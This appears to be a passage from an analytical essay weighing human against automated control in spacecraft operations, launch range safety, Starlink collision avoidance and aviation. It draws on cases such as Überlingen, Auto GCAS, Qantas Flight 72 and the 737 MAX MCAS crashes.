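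The accidents fit this pattern. SOHO's team was running a new schedule, and Hitomi's operator was doing an unfamiliar task. More autonomy might prevent some errors by reducing the number of files, but a new autonomous function also adds novelty, so the benefit may not come straight away.

Better procedures can also help. Problems on Mars Global Surveyor and three other missions led the laboratory to review how it sent commands, according to NASA's *Uplink Command Errors* (2005). It carried out nine recommendations, including giving every command a unique and clear identifier, and its later missions had a lower error rate. The following year, controllers sent Mars Global Surveyor the upload that led to its loss. The review may still have reduced errors, since one accident is weak evidence about an error rate, but part of the drop could also have come from sending fewer files or doing more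 routine work.

### What the case histories leave out

Stilwell, Quakenbush and colleagues write in *Human Factors for Space Operators* that "satellites don't have accidents in orbit; people fail on the ground". They are arguing for better management of fatigue and workload, and the experience of SOHO's overloaded team supports their argument. But the claim is true of spacecraft in general only if "people" includes whoever designed Schiaparelli's software. By that definition, every machine failure is a human failure, so the claim no longer helps anyone choose between automatic and human control.

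Lists of accidents don't settle the matter either, because they can get causes wrong. NASA's incident list attributes only one of its 38 entries to a controller's command, which would suggest that such losses are rare. That entry, about overwritten antenna data, appears under Solar Maximum Mission, a satellite that Shuttle astronauts later repaired, but it closely matches what happened to Viking 1. The list attributes SOHO's spin to antenna and gyroscope failures, although the investigators found nothing wrong aboard, and the loss of Mars Global Surveyor to an unknown solar panel failure. A count based on this list would miss these two cases, which are among the best-documented mistakes by controllers.

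Prokop (2024), NASA's technical fellow for software, noted that very little literature describes how software fails in systems that control a craft in real time. *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023) helps fill this gap with a collection of incidents. The collection can show how software tends to fail but not how often, because it leaves out the flights on which the software worked.

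Successes by ground controllers and by onboard automation mostly go unrecorded. Mars Global Surveyor's controllers kept it working for years with commands that nobody had reason to investigate. When Mariner 10's star tracker locked onto flakes of paint in 1973, an automatic procedure found the right star again. Controllers of the Venus orbiter Magellan once sent command files too close together, and the craft went into safe mode, pointed its antenna at Earth and stayed in contact. According to JPL's *Magellan command error cause lost of four mapping orbits*, the mistake led to the loss of only four orbits of mapping.

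Robert Nagel's count for the X-15 appears to have no equivalent for uncrewed spacecraft. Such a count would include Magellan's safe mode as a save and the badly timed files as a human error. It would also have to credit controllers for the routine work that Magellan needed to map Venus.

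## What happened when launch safety and collision avoidance were automated?

People on the ground used to decide whether to destroy a rocket that was flying off course and whether to move a satellite out of another object's way. Onboard computers now often make both decisions. Every launch needs monitoring, and a large fleet of satellites faces possible collisions all day, so these decisions should provide better evidence about safety than the few cases of astronauts taking control.

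### The officer with the destruct command

A launch range has to protect the people who live near its pads, even if that means destroying a rocket that might have recovered. For about half a century, US ranges gave this job to an officer on the ground. In *An Autonomous Flight Safety System*, Bull and Lanzi (2008) describe how radars tracked the rocket, computers in a control centre processed the signals, and powerful transmitters could send a command to receivers aboard.

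The officer watched the instantaneous impact point, the place where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. On the Apollo-era ranges, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, "destruct lines" marked how far this point could stray. If the point crossed a line, the officer sent one signal that cut the engines and armed the explosives, then, after a short delay, a second signal that set them off.

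The impact point can move much faster than the rocket. If we ignore the air and the curve of the Earth, a rocket at height *h* with upward speed *u* and horizontal speed *v* would land a distance *vt* ahead, where

*t* = (*u* + √(*u*² + 2*gh*)) / *g*

At a height of 50 kilometres, with both speeds at 1,000 metres per second, *t* is about 245 seconds and the impact point is 245 kilometres ahead. If the engines then accelerate the rocket sideways at 20 metres per second squared, the impact point moves almost five kilometres every second. If an officer hesitates for three seconds, it moves about 15 kilometres.

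Officers did not always have good tools for such quick decisions. *Human Systems Integration (HSI) for Safety-Critical Range Operations at Wallops Flight Facility* (Null, Daiker and colleagues, 2019) reports that officers at NASA's range in Virginia had to switch displays by hand at critical moments, using a keyboard that was not aligned with their seats. One position had as many as four keyboards and mice, with no accurate way to tell which system each controlled. Better consoles would fix some of these problems, so not all of them are reasons to remove the officer.

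The officer could also destroy a rocket with people aboard. In NASA's *Deputy of the Range*, the former Shuttle manager Wayne Hale recalls a Russian colleague asking why anyone would put explosives for this purpose on a crewed spacecraft. To justify the explosives, the range's officers showed Shuttle managers a video of a Chinese rocket falling on a village.

### Moving the limits aboard

An autonomous flight safety system applies the same kind of limits from a unit on the rocket. In Bull and Lanzi's design, satellite navigation receivers and inertial sensors measure the rocket's position and speed. Several processors check the sensors against each other, reject any that disagree with the main group, and compare the predicted impact point with rules that safety staff loaded before launch. If the rocket breaks a rule, each processor issues an "arm" command and then a "fire" command, and a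 voting circuit combines their outputs. The unit works independently of the rocket's guidance, so a fault in the guidance does not disable it.

The old system had a human in the loop, but with the new one people do their part before launch. The Air Force still writes the rules. Air Force engineer Howard Schindzielorz said in Herman's *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space* that the change "essentially shifts the workload to the front-end of the launch process".

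Bob Cabana, a former Shuttle commander who was then director of the Kennedy Space Center, thought automation could be safer than a human in the loop. He said in Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos* that an officer who sees a rocket nearing the edge of its permitted corridor may destroy it when it is already steering back, but a computer can follow the correction and wait. If he is right, a faster response both raises *d*, the chance of stopping a dangerous rocket in time, and lowers *f*, the chance of destroying a healthy one.

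Before relying on the computer, engineers ran it in *shadow mode*, alongside human control but without letting it act. NASA's team had flown prototypes on a sounding rocket in 2006 and on SpaceX's small Falcon 1 in 2007, according to ACGSC's *Autonomous Flight Safety System (AFSS)*. A unit made by ATK flew in shadow mode on a Minotaur rocket in 2013, as Keesey (2014) describes in *'Mission of Firsts' Showcased New Range-Safety Technology at NASA Wallops*. Prokop, Dorney and colleagues (2021), in *Case Studies in Verifying Spacecraft Autonomy*, count thirteen shadow flights on SpaceX's Falcon 9. On 19 February 2017, a Falcon 9 flew for the first time with only the onboard system to destroy it if necessary.

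The system had to be 99.9% reliable, with 95% confidence. Thirteen flights without a false alarm would let engineers rule out only a false alarm rate above about 21%. Demonstrating 99.9% reliability through flights alone would take about 3,000 flights without an error. A rocket that stays on course also can't show whether the system would destroy one that didn't. Shadow mode was therefore a useful check on *f* but provided little evidence about *d*, for which engineers had to rely on ground tests and simulated failures.

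NASA still needed to be sure that the computer would not destroy a healthy rocket with astronauts aboard. By January 2021, every Falcon 9 since the 2017 flight had used the system, according to Prokop and colleagues. That includes the rocket that launched Hurley and Behnken in 2020.

### Cheaper and more frequent launches

MIT Technology Review's *Here Is the Safety Trick That Will Help SpaceX Fly You* (2017) and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* give some measures of how much less work a launch took after launch safety was automated.

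| | Officer on the ground | Onboard system |
|---|---|---|
| Workers on the ground | 245 | 82 |
| Range systems to use or staff | About 16 | About 5 |
| Objects the system can handle at once | 2 | No such limit |

But the Space Force, which took over the ranges from the Air Force, expected to free only 13 staff once every company had switched. The much larger drop in the table probably includes people who had other work between launches.

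SpaceX estimated that the system halved its range-related expenses, according to Prokop and colleagues. Bull and Lanzi had put the average range cost of an Atlas or Delta launch attempt at about $500,000. If Falcon 9's costs were similar, the saving was small compared with a launch price of tens of millions of dollars. The time saved was probably worth more, because the Air Force had needed several days to reconfigure its equipment between different rockets. The Air Force's old system also could not have followed all three boosters of a Falcon Heavy as they returned to land.

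In 2017 the Air Force hoped that Cape Canaveral could support 48 launches a year by 2020, about three times its recent average. The Cape and Vandenberg, in California, together supported 175 launches in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White House Policy Sets Goal of Supporting 1,000 Rocket Launches a Year*. Automation made this pace easier to sustain, but reusable boosters and SpaceX's need to launch its own Starlink internet satellites probably contributed more to the increase.

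The ranges have been slower to retire the old system. Null and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the Air Force's main ranges would switch in 2022. In a memo that November, General John Raymond called for all launches to be autonomous by the start of fiscal 2026, according to Defense Daily (2020). Under a range planning document from AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm, the spaceports would end ground-based destruct services only after fiscal 2030.

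Europe has kept its officers for now. Euronews' *Neutralisation protocol* (2026) showed the team in French Guiana that tracks the Ariane 6 rocket and can destroy it. In June 2026, the French space agency CNES announced that Safran Space would develop an onboard decision unit and demonstrate it in flight (CNES, 2026). CNES expects the switch could begin in 2030. Its reasons include reusable rockets and more frequent launches as well as safety.

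### Electron, Ariane 5 and Starship

On 25 May 2017, safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron although the rocket was working properly. Four minutes after liftoff from New Zealand, ground equipment temporarily lost contact with it, and the officials followed their procedure for missing data. NASA Watch's *Rocket Lab Completes Post-Flight Analysis* quotes the company's finding that Electron was on its planned path. Peter Beck, the company's head, blamed the lost contact on "an incorrect tick box". According to SpaceTech Asia, a contractor had not switched on forward error correction, which repairs errors in radio data.

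This was a false intervention but a reasonable one, since an officer who can't see a rocket has to assume it might be heading toward people. An onboard system would not have needed the faulty ground equipment, but it could still lose its own navigation data, and its designers have to decide in advance how long it should then wait before destroying the rocket. By December 2019, Rocket Lab had flown Electron with an onboard system, Defense Daily reported.

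On 25 January 2018, safety officers in French Guiana let Ariane 5 flight VA241 continue even though it veered 20 degrees south of its planned course from the first seconds. Arianespace, the launch company, reported that the inertial units, which measure the rocket's motion, needed an alignment of 70 degrees for this mission, but somebody had specified the usual 90. The rocket therefore followed the wrong course with nothing broken aboard. It put both satellites into a tilted orbit, and they used their own engines to reach their intended positions.

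In *Fiabilité du lanceur Ariane* ("Reliability of the Ariane launcher"), Bastien Lachaud, a member of the French parliament, said the rocket had flown over the town of Kourou. Frédérique Vidal, the research minister, replied that it had come closer to the town than earlier flights but had not flown over it. She also said it had never been dangerous, because it was working perfectly. But a rocket that is working perfectly can still be dangerous on the wrong course, because it may come closer to people than anyone has planned for, which leaves less room if an engine then fails.

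A later CNES presentation, Buchaillot's (2024) *Space Launch and Reentry Activities from Europe's Spaceport (CSG) in French Guiana*, says the safety team destroys a rocket that crosses the limit of its safety corridor. The team did not do so in 2018. Spaceflight101's *A Bizarre Failure Scenario Emerges for Ariane 5 Mission Anomaly* suggests that the officers may have held back because the rocket was stable and its impact point never passed over Brazil. Seradata's *Arianespace knows cause of Ariane 5 flight deviation* (2018) adds that tracking stations were pointing in the wrong direction later in the flight, and that nobody knew where the rocket was for most of the flight.

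An onboard system with its own satellite navigation would have tracked VA241's actual position. If it had relied on the misaligned inertial units, it might have detected no error. Even with perfect data, the outcome would have depended on the system's rules. A system that enforced a strict corridor could have destroyed a rocket that went on to deliver both satellites, while one that protected only populated land might have let it continue, as the officers did.

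On Starship's first full flight, on 20 April 2023, the rocket lost engines, then steering, and began to tumble over the Gulf of Mexico. The onboard system correctly gave the destruct command and the charges fired, but the vehicle stayed in one piece for about another 40 seconds. An officer's command would have set off the same charges with the same result. SpaceX strengthened the destruct system before the next flight, that November, when the system broke up the upper stage after a fire.

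### Whether the public became safer

By 2017, no launch licensed by the FAA had killed or seriously injured a member of the public, so automation could not improve that record. Bull and Lanzi give the same reliability requirement, 99.9%, for the old ground equipment and its replacement. Their stated aim was to reproduce the officers' decisions in software, which would preserve safety but not necessarily improve it.

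Automation should still bring some improvement, because the onboard system can act several seconds sooner and can protect people beyond the reach of the range's transmitters. Researchers could measure the difference by giving officers and software the same simulated failures and comparing how often each acted too late or destroyed a healthy rocket, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

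### When a satellite should move

Collision avoidance relies on probabilities because nobody knows exactly where two satellites will be when they pass. The US military tracks objects in orbit and warns operators of predicted close approaches. An operator then calculates the chance of a collision from the predicted miss distance, the uncertainty in both positions and the sizes of the two objects.

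Suppose the uncertainty is the same in every direction across the path of approach, with standard deviation *σ*. If *m* is the predicted miss distance and *R* is the combined radius of the two objects, and *R* is much smaller than *σ*, the probability of collision is approximately

*P* = (*R*² / 2*σ*²) × exp(−*m*² / 2*σ*²)

This is the area in which the objects would touch, π*R*², multiplied by the probability density at the predicted miss distance. The table uses a combined radius *R* of 10 metres and a predicted miss distance of 200 metres.

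| Uncertainty (*σ*) | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 50 m | 1 in 150,000 |
| 100 m | 1 in 1,500 |
| 1,000 m | 1 in 20,000 |

A predicted miss of 200 metres is fairly safe if tracking is precise. With moderate uncertainty, the calculated probability of collision rises, but with very poor tracking it falls again because the other object could be almost anywhere. A low probability can therefore mean that the operator has too little information to recognise a danger.

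Many operators move a satellite if the probability of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. At that threshold, 9,999 out of 10,000 manoeuvres are made when no collision would have happened anyway. Moving the satellite can still be sensible, because a small manoeuvre uses little fuel and a collision can destroy both satellites and leave debris in orbit for years.

### Aeolus and the missed messages

In 2019 ESA and SpaceX handled a collision warning mostly by email. ESA's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus was due to pass close to Starlink 44, one of the first Starlink internet satellites, which SpaceX had moved to a low orbit. When they first discussed it on 28 August, the estimated chance of a collision was about 1 in 50,000, and SpaceX said it did not plan to move its satellite. New tracking data later raised the estimate above 1 in 1,000. SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had kept its on-call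 operator from seeing the later messages.

ESA moved Aeolus on 2 September, half an orbit before the encounter, and the satellites passed safely. Human review worked at ESA, where analysts followed the warnings and prepared a manoeuvre, but at SpaceX one failed notification left the human out of the decision. SpaceX had already announced that its satellites would avoid collisions automatically, but the encounter shows that such a system also needs a reliable way for other operators to reach a person.

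### Starlink's onboard decisions

Starlink satellites now receive collision warnings from the ground, then plan and carry out avoidance manoeuvres without a person approving each one. SpaceX's staff are "on the loop", meaning they supervise the system. The satellites originally manoeuvred when the chance of a collision exceeded 1 in 100,000. SpaceX has since lowered that threshold to about 3 in 10 million, which is far more cautious than the usual 1 in 10,000.

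SpaceX reported to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the fleet, that it made 25,299 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2023 and 144,404 in the six months to May 2025. The total for the year to November 2025 was roughly 300,000, or about 800 a day. If a person spent an hour reviewing each one, SpaceX would need about 100 people working eight hours a day, every day of the year. Full human review of every manoeuvre is hardly practical for a fleet this large with such a low threshold for manoeuvring.

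These counts rose almost sixfold in two years partly because the fleet roughly doubled and SpaceX lowered its threshold, so its satellites now manoeuvre to avoid objects they previously wouldn't have. The increase therefore doesn't measure how much more dangerous orbit became. The counts also don't measure how many collisions the system prevented. Without the manoeuvres, the expected number of collisions from the 144,404 encounters would have been about 0.14 if each had a 1 in 1,000,000 probability of collision, or about 14 if each had a 1 in 10,000 probability.

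### Agreeing which side moves

Two satellites that both manoeuvre to avoid a collision can end up closer together. In March 2021, NASA and SpaceX signed an agreement to prevent this. Starlink satellites move out of the way of NASA's spacecraft, and NASA normally does not manoeuvre its own. NASA gave up some of its freedom to intervene because a human-directed manoeuvre could interfere with the automatic one. Airline crews have faced a similar danger when a controller and an onboard warning system gave them conflicting instructions.

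Other operators had to settle case by case which satellite would move. In April 2021, SpaceX switched off automatic avoidance on one Starlink satellite so that its competitor OneWeb could move a satellite without the Starlink moving too. The companies later disagreed about how dangerous the encounter had been, but switching the system off was a sound way to let OneWeb plan its manoeuvre. Later that year, China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites. It said that one of them was manoeuvring continuously and that the operator's intentions were unclear. The United States replied that neither encounter had met its threshold for an emergency warning.

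SpaceX shares its satellites' predicted paths, which partly answers the complaint about opacity. But a path downloaded in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon if the satellite has since maneuvered on its own. A low risk threshold for maneuvering makes this more common. It reduces the risk in each encounter SpaceX knows about but gives everyone else more changes to track.

SpaceX has made the same complaint about others. In December 2025, Michael Nicolls, who leads Starlink engineering, said that a satellite from a Chinese launch had passed within about 200 metres of a Starlink satellite and that, as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with other operators. The launch company, CAS Space, said it had chosen its launch time to avoid known satellites and that the encounter came almost 48 hours after the satellites separated from its rocket.

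In January 2026, SpaceX described another encounter from late 2025. A satellite whose operator was not sharing its path was due to miss a Starlink by about nine kilometres. Five hours before the encounter, it changed course, which cut the predicted miss to about 60 metres. The Starlink responded within an hour, but only because SpaceX's own tracking network had spotted the change. SpaceX published this account to promote that network, but it is a good example of a case where exchanging emails might have been too slow.

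Thiele and colleagues, in *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025), estimated that if satellites in low orbit lost the ability to manoeuvre, a collision would be likely in less than a week, compared with several months in 2018. The estimate shows how much now depends on avoidance systems continuing to work, though it does not predict that they will fail. A software fault that disabled one company's whole fleet would be far more serious than one missed message about Aeolus.

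Through 2025, no operator had publicly reported a collision between a working Starlink and another operational satellite. That is encouraging given the number of close approaches, but it doesn't show that onboard decisions are safer than human ones, because the fleet would never have been run this way by hand and there is no human record to compare it with. A fair test would replay the same warnings and tracking data to analysts and to the software, then compare the total collision risk that remained after each had acted. It would also have to include the extra risk to other operators when avoidance maneuvers made their predictions out of date.

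## What does aviation's record show about overriding automation?

Airlines make more than 30 million flights a year, while the Space Shuttle made 135 in three decades. Aviation therefore has a much larger accident record than spaceflight. Investigators can often use cockpit recordings to reconstruct what the machine did, what the crew knew and when somebody took over. The record also includes cases in which the automation overrode the human, which is rare in space.

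### A system that takes control from the pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. A pilot can pass out when a hard turn draws blood away from the brain, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate too hard on a target. According to Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

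Warnings did not solve the problem, because an unconscious pilot can't respond to them and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the F-16 in late 2014, flies the recovery itself. It predicts the aircraft's path from its position, its performance and a digital terrain map. According to Lockheed Martin, if the system predicts an imminent collision with the ground, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 G (five times the force of gravity). It then returns control to the pilot.

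The system waits until the pilot has only 1.5 seconds left to begin a recovery. If we ignore the roll and treat the pull-up as part of a circle, an aircraft loses a height of roughly

*h* = *v*²(1 − cos *γ*) / (*g*(*n* − 1))

where *v* is its speed, *γ* the angle of its dive, *g* gravity and *n* the number of Gs. At 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, a 5 G pull-up takes about 210 metres. The aircraft falls another 190 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the system would act at about 400 metres. A warning that gave the pilot five seconds to react would have to sound at more than 800 metres. Fighter pilots often dive lower than that on purpose, so they would hear many false alarms.

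Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto GCAS, credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. One was a student who passed out during training and woke up as the aircraft was recovering. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada within six months of each other and were also saved by the system. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that a trainee from an allied country, who also passed out and survived, later met members of the squadron that had tested the system. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that the system also saved three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. The F-22 has a single seat, so the two counts add up to 16 pilots.

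It is unusually easy to judge what would have happened without these interventions, because an unconscious pilot diving at the ground has only seconds to wake up. The system's overall success rate is less certain. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but that figure is its designers' estimate of how it would have performed in past accidents. To check it, researchers would also need to count the equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway.

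### What pilots thought before and after

Engineers had been working on the system since 1983 or earlier, and it met "fierce resistance from the pilot community", according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation from a society of air safety investigators. Pilots particularly disliked nuisance activations, in which the system took over when they were flying low on purpose and had the aircraft under control. In the break-even test, a nuisance activation is a false intervention by the machine instead of the pilot.

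*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' three principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collision. Avoiding collision is the system's purpose, but it comes last because almost every flight is safe without the system. If the system interfered even occasionally, it could do more harm than good, and pilots would switch it off.

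To find out when an intervention would stop being a nuisance, test pilots flew toward terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. These tests produced the 1.5-second limit. Earlier designs used height above the ground, which is a poor measure because the time left also depends on the speed and angle of the dive.

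Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 test pilots who had flown with the system before it entered service, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. Eleven of them drew how their trust had changed relative to what they thought the system could do. They tended to start with too little trust and end with only slightly too little. Most were comfortable with a computer that does the whole job and then tells the human what it did.

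Yet some pilots said the system would be good for their colleagues and unnecessary for themselves. The researchers also found decision makers who believed that good pilots don't crash. There were also rumours that the system had failed on an aircraft that crashed, although that aircraft didn't have it installed.

Too much trust was also a concern. Three of the 15 said the system would change how they flew, and one reported feeling more comfortable flying lower. The head-up display shows two arrowheads that move toward each other as the system gets closer to acting. They help pilots anticipate when it will act, but pilots could also use them to judge how low they could fly. If pilots take more risks because they expect the system to save them, some of the safety benefit is lost.

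These test pilots had helped develop the system, so they may have judged it kindly. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year of interviews with ordinary F-16 pilots. These pilots generally welcomed the system and trusted it about as much as they should, partly because it had saved people. Activations did not damage a pilot's reputation, which the researchers hadn't expected. The researchers also found that the arrowheads might change how pilots flew on operations, as some of the test pilots had feared.

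Pilots can override the system or switch it off. This reduces safety little when the pilot is unconscious and can't interfere, but a disoriented pilot could fight a correct recovery. Neither the Air Force nor Lockheed Martin appears to have published how often pilots override the system and with what result. The US Navy now plans to fit it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week.

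### The collision over Überlingen

Airliners carry a different safety system, the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which gives pilots instructions but doesn't move the controls. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates when they will be closest. At high altitude, it gives a traffic warning about 48 seconds before that moment and an instruction to climb or descend at about 35 seconds. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. Each crew should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, without asking a controller first.

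On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling both, while also using a second screen about three metres away to handle a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance had shut down the visual alert that would have shown the conflict, and the telephones weren't working. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried three times to call, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

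The timeline comes from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | Crew begin to descend as TCAS tells them to climb | TCAS tells the crew to descend, and they obey |
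| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS tells the crew to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS tells the crew to climb faster | |

A copilot with no official duties on the Tupolev pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The pilot at the controls then pulled back slightly, and the descent stopped getting steeper. A second later the controller repeated the instruction to descend, and the pilot pushed forward again. The controller also told them the Boeing was to their right, when it was to their left. The Boeing's crew reported that they were descending on TCAS instructions, but by then the controller was busy with the late arrival. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

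The Tupolev's crew followed a human instruction instead of a correct one from TCAS. This had the same result as overriding a machine, though it wasn't strictly an override because TCAS wasn't flying the aircraft. Distrust of automation doesn't fully explain their decision, because both crews acted as they had been trained. The Tupolev crew's flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool for avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional one, while the Boeing's crew had learned to follow TCAS even if a controller disagreed.

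If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the planes would not have collided. They might also have survived if the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level, because the Tupolev was more than 1,100 feet below its original altitude when they collided. The planes hit each other because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. NASA and SpaceX avoid the same problem in orbit by agreeing in advance which satellite moves.

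A similar collision had nearly happened over Japan in January 2001. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed although TCAS told them to climb, while the other aircraft was descending on TCAS instructions. The 747 dived under the other aircraft just in time, seriously injuring nine people. A few weeks after the Überlingen collision, Japan published its recommendation that crews always follow TCAS.

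In March 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, adopted stronger rules, which took effect that November. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may disregard TCAS only if following it would endanger the aircraft. Engineers also changed the software in 2008 so that it could more readily reverse its instructions when two aircraft were both climbing or both descending, which protects a crew that follows TCAS when the other crew does not.

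Crews did not always follow the rule. In a near-collision that Swiss investigators reported on in 2013, one crew began to follow TCAS and then switched to the controller's instructions. The aircraft passed within 50 feet of each other vertically, though they were about a kilometre apart horizontally.

### Drones that land themselves

Military drones seem to offer a more direct comparison, because remote pilots land some types and software lands others. In 2004 Kevin Williams, a researcher at the FAA, reviewed US military drone accidents and calculated the share that involved human factors. The Defense Department published accident rates for the same types the following year. The last column below is the product of the two figures, which is only a rough estimate because the two sources did not cover exactly the same accidents.

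| Drone | Who landed it | Serious accidents per 100,000 hours | Share involving human factors | Rough rate involving human factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | Pilot in a ground station | 20 | 67% | 13 |
| Hunter | Pilot beside the runway | 47 | 47% | 22 |
| Global Hawk | Software | 88 | 33% | 29 |
| Shadow | Software | 191 | 21% | 40 |
| Pioneer | Usually a pilot beside the runway | 281 | 28% | 79 |

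Per hour flown, the Shadow had more accidents involving human factors than the Predator did. Human factors played a part in only a fifth of the Shadow's accidents, compared with two-thirds of the Predator's, partly because the Shadow had so many other failures. These percentages are therefore weak evidence for automatic landing, though people sometimes cite them for that purpose. The Global Hawk's figures are even less informative, because Williams had only three accidents to classify.

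Pilots' mistakes strengthen the case for automatic landing. Landing errors by pilots accounted for seven of the 32 accidents involving Hunter drones and 46 of the 239 involving Pioneers. Unlike software, a pilot standing beside the runway can easily steer the wrong way when the drone turns to fly toward them, because its left and right are then reversed from the pilot's point of view.

Automation does not remove human error altogether. After one Shadow drone's automatic landing failed, the crew commanded its engine to stop. The command was still active when the same ground station took control of another Shadow in the air, and that drone's engine stopped too.

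The aircraft are too different for their overall accident rates to settle the question. The Shadow is a small, cheap drone that takes off from a catapult and lands on short strips, while the Predator is several times heavier and uses ordinary runways. The Shadow also lands more often per flight hour. If its flights lasted five hours and the Predator's lasted 20, the Shadow would land 20,000 times in 100,000 hours and the Predator 5,000. The Shadow would then have one accident in about 105 flights and the Predator one in 250, so its accident rate would be less than three times the Predator's per flight, compared with almost ten times per hour.

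The Army's Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator that lands itself, would make a fairer comparison, though researchers would still have to allow for its different engine and later introduction. The Washington Post reported in 2014 that the Predator's rate had fallen from 13.7 serious accidents per 100,000 hours in its first dozen years to 4.8 since 2009, while remote pilots were still landing it. A good study would compare landing accidents per landing for similar drones in the same years, but the services don't appear to have published one.

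### When the automation was wrong

On 7 October 2008, the pilots of Qantas Flight 72 had to recover their airliner from an upset caused by its own software. The Airbus A330, with 315 people aboard, was cruising at 37,000 feet near Western Australia when one of its three flight data units began sending false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

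The flight control software was supposed to ignore such spikes by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then returning to the live data. This time another spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, and the software accepted it. The software reacted as though the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down, throwing people against the ceiling. The captain, Kevin Sullivan, pulled back on the control stick, but the aircraft took about two seconds to respond. The aircraft lost 650 feet before the crew brought it back to its previous altitude.

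Less than three minutes later it happened again, and the aircraft lost another 400 feet. The crew landed at Learmonth, a nearby airfield, while the faulty unit kept setting off false warnings. The accident injured 119 people, 12 of them seriously, but nobody died.

The pilots could not have prevented most of the injuries, which happened before they could react. But they leveled the aircraft, worked out that they couldn't trust its warnings and chose somewhere to land. Their stick commands also went through the computers that had caused the dive, so they had to wait for a response. NASA prefers an independent flight control system on crewed spacecraft for much the same reason. The fault was extremely rare, however, and investigators knew of no other such dive in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340.

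Two Boeing 737 MAX crews were unable to recover after software called MCAS pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. If the angle of attack seemed too high, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to lower the nose. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they let go. They could also cut power to the motor that moved the tail and move the tail themselves by turning a wheel.

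On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. With help from a third pilot riding in the cockpit, the crew cut power to the trim motor and completed the flight. The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times without finding the cause, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

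Boeing then reminded pilots to cut the power to the motor. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew did so after another sensor failed. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the forces on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

Only one of these three crews saved the aircraft. Three flights are too few to estimate *d*, the chance that people correct a failure in time, but Boeing clearly overestimated *d* by assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crews had to diagnose a system they didn't know existed.

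The crashes are strong evidence against counting on an override to make up for poor automation. They are weaker evidence that pilots should always have more control, because a simple comparison of the two sensors could have stopped MCAS from acting. Boeing's repair improved both the automation and the pilots' ability to override it. MCAS now compares the sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and can't push harder than the pilots can pull.

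### Malfunctions that never become accidents

Accident records leave out most of what airline pilots do about failing equipment. In 2013, a working group from the FAA and the aviation industry used reports from trained observers who had ridden in cockpits on ordinary flights. Crews had to deal with a malfunction on about 20% of those flights.

In 2019, NASA researchers led by Jon Holbrook used the estimate that pilots manage a malfunction on 20% of flights to argue that safety studies pay too much attention to human error. From 2007 to 2016, airliners made about 244 million flights and had 388 accidents. If human error contributed to 80% of the accidents, as people often estimate, it contributed to about 310. At the 20% rate, pilots would have managed a malfunction on almost 49 million flights, or about 157,000 for each accident involving human error.

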